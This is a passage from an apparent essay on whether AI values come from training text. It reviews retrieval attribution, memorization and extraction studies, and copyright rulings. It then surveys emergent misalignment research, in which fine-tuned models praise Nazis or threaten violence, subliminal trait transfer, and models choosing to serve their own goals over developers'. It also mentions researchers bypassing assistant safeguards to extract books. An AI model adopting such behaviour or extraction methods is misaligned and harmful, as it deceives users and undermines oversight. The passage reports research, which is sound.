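Whether a cited source produced an assistant's advice or only supports it matters for blame. If an assistant recommends reporting a colleague and cites the company handbook, the colleague may hold the company responsible. But if the assistant would have given the same advice without the handbook, the company's rule only supports the advice.

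### Removing a passage and asking again

The direct way to test whether a passage affects the answer is to remove it, keep everything else the same and run the generator again. Let v(S) be the probability that the answer recommends reporting when the generator receives the set of passages S. The effect of passage A is v(S) minus v(S without A). Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, as in the swap test. The experimenter also has to stop the retriever from filling the gap with the next passage on its list, or the test will measure the effect of replacing A rather than removing it.

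Removing passages one at a time can miss the effect of duplicates. Suppose passages A and B both contain "report any theft", and the probability v is 0.2 with neither passage and 0.9 with either or both (invented numbers). Removing only A or only B leaves v at 0.9, so each appears to have no effect, although together they raise v by 0.7.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging a passage's effect over all the sets it could join. A adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when it comes first and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when it comes after B, so its value is 0.35. B's is also 0.35, and the two add up to the full 0.7. This splits the credit fairly, but it does not predict what deleting one passage would do. It also takes a lot of computation, since ten passages form 1,024 possible sets.

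*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the computation by calculating Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour predictor, similar to the one in a kNN-LM, instead of for the generator. It can link a single word of an answer, such as a year or a name, to words in the passages. In the paper's tests, it identified the right source 11 to 23% more accurately than earlier methods. But it measures how much the words contribute to the nearest-neighbour predictor's output rather than the generator's.

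GDI tested removal on a live system by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 out of 34), but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Claude may have found the same claims on other sites.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) reports a much better result. Ten chatbots repeated Russian claims 20% of the time, while a system with NewsGuard's filters never did. But NewsGuard sells the data behind the filters. It also gave the model a written rebuttal of each claim, in addition to excluding unreliable sites. The rebuttals may account for most of the improvement, which would mean that adding text helped more than removing it.

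### Citations that move

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether adding a few words to a passage could change which passage a model cited. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

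On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, 13% of citations (145 of 1,123) moved to the altered passage, compared with only 3% on a set using ordinary web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the leading assistants.

A moved citation is good evidence that the model chose what to cite by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the original passage played no part in the answer, since the model may have used the Ledger article both times and mislabelled it once. Even a citation that doesn't move may have been added after the answer was formed. Only a removal test would show whether the answer depended on the article.

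### AI search summaries

Outsiders can check whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the claims made there, but not whether a page caused a claim, because they cannot remove the page from Google's system and run the search again. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited pages, and 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Google told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages.

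In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers identified 24,060 statements in medical overviews but could check only 12,175 against a cited source. The rest had no citation or cited a page the researchers could not recover. One overview included an instruction to keep a child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

More credible sources would not necessarily make overviews more accurate. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's overviews were more credible on average than the other first-page results, but that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim it was cited for. This counts against the idea that alignment is only curation, at least for accuracy. Google's selection was also hard to follow from outside, as nearly 30% of the cited sites were not on the first page of results for the same search, and overviews appeared less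 often for politically sensitive subjects.

Counting supported claims is little help in assessing values, because a cited page can confirm a deadline for reporting theft but can hardly confirm a judgement that keeping quiet would be unfair. Even perfect citations would only partly explain why an answer gives the advice it does. An answer written from passages 1, 2 and 3 in the table of ten could cite each one accurately, and a removal test could confirm that the answer depended on them. Its advice to report the colleague would still be due partly to the rule that ranked those passages first, and the reader would see no link to the seven that the retriever left out.

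## Text memorized during training

A model that consults no datastore can still repeat a passage someone wrote, because training may have stored it in the model's parameters. The first step of the corpus argument is that an output consists of fragments people wrote, and memorization is the most direct way for this to be true of such a model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that some estimates of how much training text language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, and warn that each applies only to particular models, texts and tests. Memorization is hard to estimate partly because it is hard to decide what counts as evidence of it.

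### Memorized or just predictable

Suppose a staff handbook contains the words "Staff must report any theft by a colleague to a manager", and a model given all but the last word continues with "manager". If the handbook was in the training data, the model might have memorized the wording. But a model trained without the handbook would probably write "manager" too, since staff usually report things to managers.

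*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) explains what someone must show to claim that a model has memorized text. A model has memorized a passage if training left enough information in its parameters for it to give that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means prompting the model so that it reproduces a memorized passage. Text is merely predictable if a capable model would give it a high probability without having trained on it. Extraction tends to understate memorization because models never reliably reproduce some of the text they have memorized. Counting predictable text as memorized makes memorization look more common than it is.

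One earlier method counted a quotation as memorized if researchers could find a shorter prompt that made the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended, so the method can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

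Their remedy is a matched comparison. Researchers score a passage from the training data, for example by the probability the model gives it, and then score comparable passages that the model cannot have seen. They work out

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages and k is how many of them score at least as high as the training passage. A small p means that unseen text rarely does so well. The researchers choose a cut-off in advance, which limits how often the test wrongly reports memorization.

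In an invented example, a model is given the first ten words of the handbook's rule on theft and assigns the remaining nine a probability of 0.03. The researchers compare this with 99 rules from handbooks written after the model's training. If 11 of those rules score 0.03 or more, p is 12/100, or 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.05, the researchers could not claim that the model had memorized the rule. If none of the 99 scores that high, p is 1/100, and they could claim this. A high p doesn't rule out memorization, because another prompt might get the model to reproduce the rule.

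Cooper and colleagues ran this comparison on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training period and 5,000 from entries dated after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it continued the passage word for word.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
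|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, the false-positive rate is 1.84%, about 24% of the 7.54% rate for training text. A study that tested only training passages would have attributed all 7.54% to memorization. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

Fifty tokens is roughly 35 to 40 English words, about twice the length of the handbook's rule. A phrase like "talk to them first" is so short and ordinary that finding it in the training data would be almost no evidence of where the model got it.

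### What a model has memorized and what people can get out

Cooper and colleagues also tested how much of whole books Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. They compared each book with a later one by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping* and removed the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which probably appeared elsewhere in the training data. By this standard, Llama had memorized more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

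Nobody could get most of that text out by asking. Unseen prose scored so low that a 50-token passage could count as memorized with a probability of only about 10⁻²¹. The chance that a passage with probability p appears at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of obtaining the text takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the word-for-word share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%.

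Commercial assistants have further training and filters that should make extraction harder. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these assistants in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book that appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. The table gives the results of one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

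| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

This is the most striking evidence that a commercial model can store a whole book, but it isn't typical. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments yielded 10% of the text or less. Claude produced nearly all of two of them, along with two older books in the public domain. The researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so a random sample would probably have yielded less.

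They do not claim to have extracted as much text as possible from any model. They also do not claim that the figures rank the models by risk, since the settings differed between runs. They make no general claim about how much of other books the models would reproduce. All four models are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for the assistants of late 2026.

### What comes out without an attack

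Someone who works to extract a novel wants that novel. For the corpus argument, it matters more how often models repeat training text when nobody is trying to make them. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, call this tendency memorization propensity. They measured it in three open models with searchable training corpora:

- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, trained on openly licensed English text called Common Pile;
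- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on a mixture of Danish text (Dynaword) and Common Pile;
- OLMo 3 32B, trained on a much larger corpus called Dolma 3, most of it from the web.

Each model generated 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings. One setting, designed to elicit training text, used the first 50 tokens of a training document as the prompt. The others used no prompt, one common word, an everyday sentence, or a sentence close in subject and style to the training data. The researchers removed any of these sentences that already occurred in the corpus. The table shows how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

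| Model and corpus searched | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Sentence close to the training data | Opening of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

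The propensity score compares one of the first four settings with the last:

score = rate without elicitation / (rate without elicitation + rate with elicitation)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. Comma produced long matches in 94 outputs after everyday sentences and in 1,358 after openings of training documents, so its score is 94 / (94 + 1,358) = 0.065. DFM Decoder scored 0.049 on Common Pile and 0.035 on Dynaword, and OLMo 3 scored 0.079. OLMo 3 scored 0.82 without a prompt, because it then repeated training text far more often than when the researchers tried to elicit it.

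That last result supports the corpus argument less strongly than it first appears to. The researchers inspected 100 matched outputs that OLMo 3 produced without a prompt, and 72 were code. Comma mostly repeated software licences, code and page templates, and DFM Decoder repeated formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. Such text is an unlikely source of moral advice, and people rarely use a model without a prompt.

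The everyday sentences are closer to normal use, and with them fewer than 1% of outputs contained a long match. But they are not a sample of what people ask. Some users name a book or request a quotation, which probably leads to more copying. The three models also had not been trained as assistants, and such training could raise or lower the rates.

Earlier work gave a higher figure by counting shorter matches. In 2024, Aerni and colleagues compared chat models' answers to harmless prompts with a large snapshot of the web. According to Barmina and colleagues' summary, up to 15% of the text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the snapshot. The true overlap may be higher, because the snapshot was only a substitute for the training data. But a model can also produce matches this short without having seen the text. Fifty characters is only about ten or twelve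 tokens, and at ten tokens OLMo 2 reproduced unseen text about a quarter as often as training text.

Short matches are common in human writing too. Barmina and colleagues took their everyday sentences from a collection by volunteers, and 826 of the 2,000 English ones occurred word for word in OLMo 3's corpus, though some may be there because the collection itself is online. With fragments this short, the first step of the corpus argument would again be true of people as well as models.

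### Repetition and scripture

A passage that occurs once in the corpus has little effect on the parameters, and later training on other text may partly undo that effect. If a passage occurs a thousand times, pretraining keeps favouring the same words in the same order. A large model's parameters also cannot hold its whole corpus word for word, so the model keeps some passages exactly and only general patterns from the rest.

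Barmina and colleagues found that models reproduced a passage more often when the training data contained more copies of it. Given the first half of a 100-token passage that occurred once in Common Pile, Comma reproduced the second half in 0.9% of its outputs. The rate was 48.5% for passages with ten or more copies, although the researchers had only 26 such passages. The effect was much weaker in OLMo 3, whose rate rose from 0.2% to 2.8%. Comma also reproduced text that wasn't repeated. In 6.6% of its outputs without a prompt, a long match with the corpus began with 50 tokens that occur there only once.

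Lemley and Cooper describe an extreme contrast between two novels in Llama 3.1 70B's training data. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening. It wrote a different story when given the opening of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but correctly named the hero James Stark. Harry Potter's fame may explain the difference, since far more people have quoted or copied the book online. The *Sandman Slim* result shows that a model can learn something from a book without memorizing its wording.

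If repetition has the same effect on moral writing, models should have memorized the most quoted religious and moral passages especially well. This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured how memorization of such passages varies with the number of copies. When Barmina and colleagues gave Comma everyday sentences, some of its longest matches were Bible passages, which is a hint that the inference is correct.

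If this inference is right, memorization would reflect how often people quote a verse, not how many agree with it. A preacher who quotes "an eye for an eye" with approval and a critic who quotes it as barbaric both add a copy to the corpus. The model would have less wording to reproduce from a tradition that relies on speech or has few texts online. It might then have to paraphrase that tradition's teachings, which would leave more room for the kind of distortion that GPT-3 introduced into de Beauvoir's writing.

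It would also be hard to test. Cooper and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so there is no unseen text that perfectly matches the old ones. The same is true of the Bible. Researchers could use new verses in a similar style, but the match would be looser. "Thou shalt not steal" is also so short that even a word-for-word reproduction by a model would be weak evidence of memorization.

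Even perfect memorization would leave most moral questions open. A model that can recite both "an eye for an eye" and "turn the other cheek" has conflicting advice about how to treat a colleague who steals, and it still needs some way to choose.

### Does the model contain the text?

Whether OpenAI's models keep copies of their training text, which the company denies, depends on what counts as a copy. Nobody can point to the parameters that hold a particular sentence, as they could to the part of a disk that holds a file. Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases, and Cooper, a computer scientist, consider what this means under American law. No American court has yet decided the question.

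Lemley and Cooper compare a model with Microsoft Word and with a compressed photograph. Word has every letter needed to write *Harry Potter*, but it doesn't contain the book, because the user would have to type the whole text to get it out. A compressed photograph is stored in a form that looks nothing like the original, yet people would call it a copy, because a program can easily restore the picture. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to apply a similar functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain *Harry Potter* but, on present evidence, not *Sandman Slim*.

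The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces perhaps once in a thousand attempts. If the model contains that one output, it seems also to contain the other 999, which nobody had written before. But the memorized text might be 100,000 times as likely as any of the others, which distinguishes it from them. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that the model has memorized such a work but probably doesn't contain a copy in the legal sense. They find the functional test unsatisfying as policy, partly because every download of an open model would make new copies of whatever it contained, so its developer would be exposed to more claims than a company that keeps its model private.

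Two European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the judge's finding that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Stability had copied Getty's photographs to train the model, but the judge held that this did not make the finished model a copy.

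On 11 November, the Regional Court of Munich I decided a case over the lyrics of nine songs, brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects music royalties. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that simple questions could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and that memorizing them counted as reproduction under copyright law, as HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs, and to pay damages, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

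The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they concerned different laws, models and evidence. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, a language model could contain nine famous songs while an image model contained none of the photographs at issue.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Getty received permission to appeal the same month. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that the law can treat something as an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy, so it could win without showing that Stable Diffusion contains any photograph. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear Getty's case.

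GEMA lost on one point that concerns values more than copying. ChatGPT had also produced altered lyrics and attributed them to the original authors, and GEMA argued that this violated the authors' personality rights. The court disagreed, finding that the changes did not seriously harm the authors' public or professional standing. Altered words can still express a view that their supposed author rejects, even when most of the wording is the author's own.

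## Values learned from training text that does not state them

Step 2 of the corpus argument is that an output has the values of the text it came from. This can be true of a memorized passage, because a model that recites a commandment repeats the values in it. But most of what a model writes is generalized from its training rather than copied from any example. Since 2025, researchers have found several cases in which training a model on text about one subject gave it values that nobody had written into that text.

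### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing code that an attacker could exploit. The users had not asked for such code, and the answers did not warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the resulting model was asked questions unrelated to code, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the new training data. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

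Most answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how general the effect was.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither produced broad misalignment, such as hostile answers to ordinary questions. Yet *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original dataset.

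The teaching control makes step 2 harder to defend. The two insecure datasets have identical answers and differ only in the requests, so any values in the code itself must be the same in both. The team's explanation was that insecure code suggests a malicious programmer only when the user didn't request it. A security expert who read the dataset might also suspect malice, but would have to guess much more to predict that the model would praise Nazis.

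Later results make the contrast less clear. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and then asked it general questions worded like requests for class materials. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when the questions had their usual wording. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the teaching version led to misaligned answers at least as often as the original (4.5 to 8%, against about 2 to 5%), though the margins of error overlap widely. An innocent request may therefore sometimes limit where the hostility appears without preventing it.

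### The same code in other models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models twice each on insecure code. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had over 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

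The training text alone did not determine how aligned a model became. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training earlier, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards.

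Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ways to get money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that was strongest on toxic speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Pushing GPT-4o along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned models the other way made them behave better. The researchers propose an explanation similar to Marks and colleagues' account of personas. Bad advice is more likely to come from nasty characters that the model learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning on it strengthens those characters, including their other habits. But *Not All Misalignment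 Is Alike* (2026) lists rival explanations based on the intent that the data imply or on the training process itself, and describes the question as open.

If Wang and colleagues are right, the corpus argument gains some support, because the hostility would have come from human writing in the pretraining corpus rather than from the fine-tuning data. But GPT-4o had already trained on that writing before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, and it did not behave like this then. Many of the people who wrote villains' lines also disapproved of the villains. And villainous text does not seem to be enough to cause the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could not reliably cause it by fine-tuning on human-written passages about such characters, although synthetic questions and answers based on the same passages did cause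 it.

### Ninety harmless facts

Insecure code is bad in itself, but in a second paper in 2025, on what they called weird generalization, Betley's group looked for harmless data with similar effects. In one experiment, they trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A birdwatcher might have recognized the period the names came from without expecting them to change the model's answers on other subjects.

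Another dataset had 90 personal questions with answers that fitted the life of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for a question about favourite composers. The team put these answers in a distinctive format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that when a question requested that format, GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without the format, it behaved normally.

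Many people like Wagner, so a reviewer who checked the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject the one about him. The facts identified Hitler only when taken together, and the model must have learned in pretraining what else Hitler stood for. Step 2 fails here if each example is a separate fragment, but it does better if the whole set is one fragment, because a reader who saw all 90 answers together could probably have guessed whom they described.

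### Numbers that pass on a preference

No amount of reading would have helped with the data used in subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats.
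2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher model's favourite. In Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Cloud and colleagues showed that misalignment can also pass between models in this way.

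The preference can be fragile. The figure of 50.4% fell to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed a standard system prompt from the training examples. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the parameters, and did not find it when they trained all the parameters. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

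A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on numbers could pass on a preference for cats. Suppose the number lists the model writes depend on a + b, its preference for cats depends on a alone, and both parameters start at 0. Fine-tuning one copy, the teacher, to prefer cats raises its a to 1, which also changes its lists because a + b is now 1. A second copy, the student, starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained on the teacher's lists until its own a + b is 1. Because the two parameters affect the lists equally, training raises each to 0.5. The student then has half the teacher's preference for cats, although it trained only on numbers. If the lists depended instead on b and a third parameter, the same training would leave the student's a at 0.

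Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. Their experiments also suggested that the effect requires the two models to share a starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with small Pythia models. They counted the runs in which the student showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group, and measured how much the probability of naming that animal rose in those runs.

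| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is then usually tiny. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student answered "cat" 57 to 80% of the time, and the Llama student only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

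This difference between students is the best reason to think that no reader could find the preference in the lists. The lists do differ from ordinary ones. When Tang, Anand and Paulo made artificial lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number, these kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, though much less in OLMo models. A statistician might therefore notice that some numbers were unusually common, but nothing about that would suggest cats. The link between the numbers and cats depends on how a particular model's parameters happen to be arranged, and a reader who has only the lists does not have those parameters. Someone who also had the model could discover the preference by experiment, training a copy on the lists, but not by reading them.

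The preference still has a human source, because somebody wrote the prompt telling the teacher model to love cats. But that prompt was not in the student model's training data, so a search of the data would not find it. Developers increasingly fine-tune on synthetic text, so a trait of the model that wrote the text could pass to the new model even if they delete every example that mentions it. The risk is greatest when the two models are closely related.

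### Changing the pretraining corpus

All these effects come from fine-tuning on small, unusual datasets. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the swap test to pretraining text, using four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. For the remaining two, they added synthetic news articles, research papers and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's. The additions made up about 1% of the training text.

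The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model could design its successor to serve either its developers' goals or its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining corpus | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
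| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The large drop in the last row supports the corpus argument, especially because it also occurred in scenarios that the added documents did not cover. The documents about bad behaviour had a much smaller effect, and none in those scenarios. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI. Many of those examples describe an AI system that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so a filter that removed every mention of AI misconduct might have deleted some of the most useful text.

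Much of the benefit remained after later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way to act as assistants, then repeated the test with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI, which had done slightly worse than the ordinary one before fine-tuning, now did better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

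The models were small, and each corpus had one training run. Choosing between two described actions is much easier than resisting a temptation in practice. The fine-tuning was also simpler than what leading developers use. Extra documents about good AI did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

A small number of examples in later training can also undo such effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a fair-minded charter instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour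 profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this second model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as the first, even though it seldom acted on it when the charter conflicted with profit.

### Containing a value and producing one

"The value comes from the corpus" can therefore mean two different things. A corpus contains a value if a competent reader could find the value in it, whether in a plain statement or in the way a story treats its characters. A corpus produces a value in a model if training that model on it makes the model express the value more than it would have after training on some other text. Using V for the rate at which a model expresses a value, as in the swap test, the amount produced is

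V(model trained on the corpus) − V(same model trained on the comparison text)

In the scenarios that the added documents covered, training on Tice and colleagues' stories about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, while training on their stories about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45% to 9%.

Readers can judge whether a corpus contains a value from the text alone, but how strongly training on it produces a value also depends on the model, the training procedure and the comparison text. Training on the cat lover's lists, which contain no preference, produces a strong one in Qwen and hardly any in Llama. The stories about badly behaved AI plainly contain bad conduct, but training on them produced none in the other scenarios.

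Step 2 treats the values in a text and the values of a system built from it as the same thing. That is reasonable for a system that shows passages word for word, because its readers see the text itself, but it is unsafe for a trained model. Anyone would recognise a collection of strict workplace rules on theft as strict, but a model trained on it might become strict or might become suspicious of employees in general, and the rules alone do not determine which.

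### Testing data by training on it

The data still caused every one of these effects, as someone who thinks alignment is curation could point out. The experimenters changed only the training text and got a different model. Choosing data well can therefore do a lot of good. Tice and colleagues improved their model by adding 1% to its corpus, and Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed GPT-4o's emergent misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. But the effects also depended on the model, since most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code did not become consistently misaligned. Curators therefore need to know how a text will affect a particular model, which they can't reliably learn by reading it.

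Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people can predict what a model will learn from its training data. They collected 6,575 small datasets that look more or less like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. They showed some of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets cause several, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%. When only the behaviour that each dataset was meant to cause counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for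 random guesses.

Ye and colleagues looked for surprising data, so most training text is probably easier to judge. Many of the effects were also small, and some did not recur when the researchers trained a model again. Still, Ye and colleagues report that data meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made it more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after the model's release.

Instead of reading the data, developers can train a model on it and examine how the model behaves. Using a small model would save money, and 72% of Ye and colleagues' datasets had the same side effect in all five of the other models they tried. But the figure was only 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, so a trial on a small model is least reliable for the datasets where developers most need it.

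A trial also has to include the right questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

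## Methods for estimating what training data did to an output

Researchers can learn how a dataset affects a model by training one on it and testing the result. Someone who objects to a finished model's answer has to work backwards from the answer to the training text that influenced it. Suppose a model without retrieval tells a user to keep quiet about a colleague's theft. Data attribution methods estimate how much each document in the training corpus contributed to that answer.

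### Training again without a document

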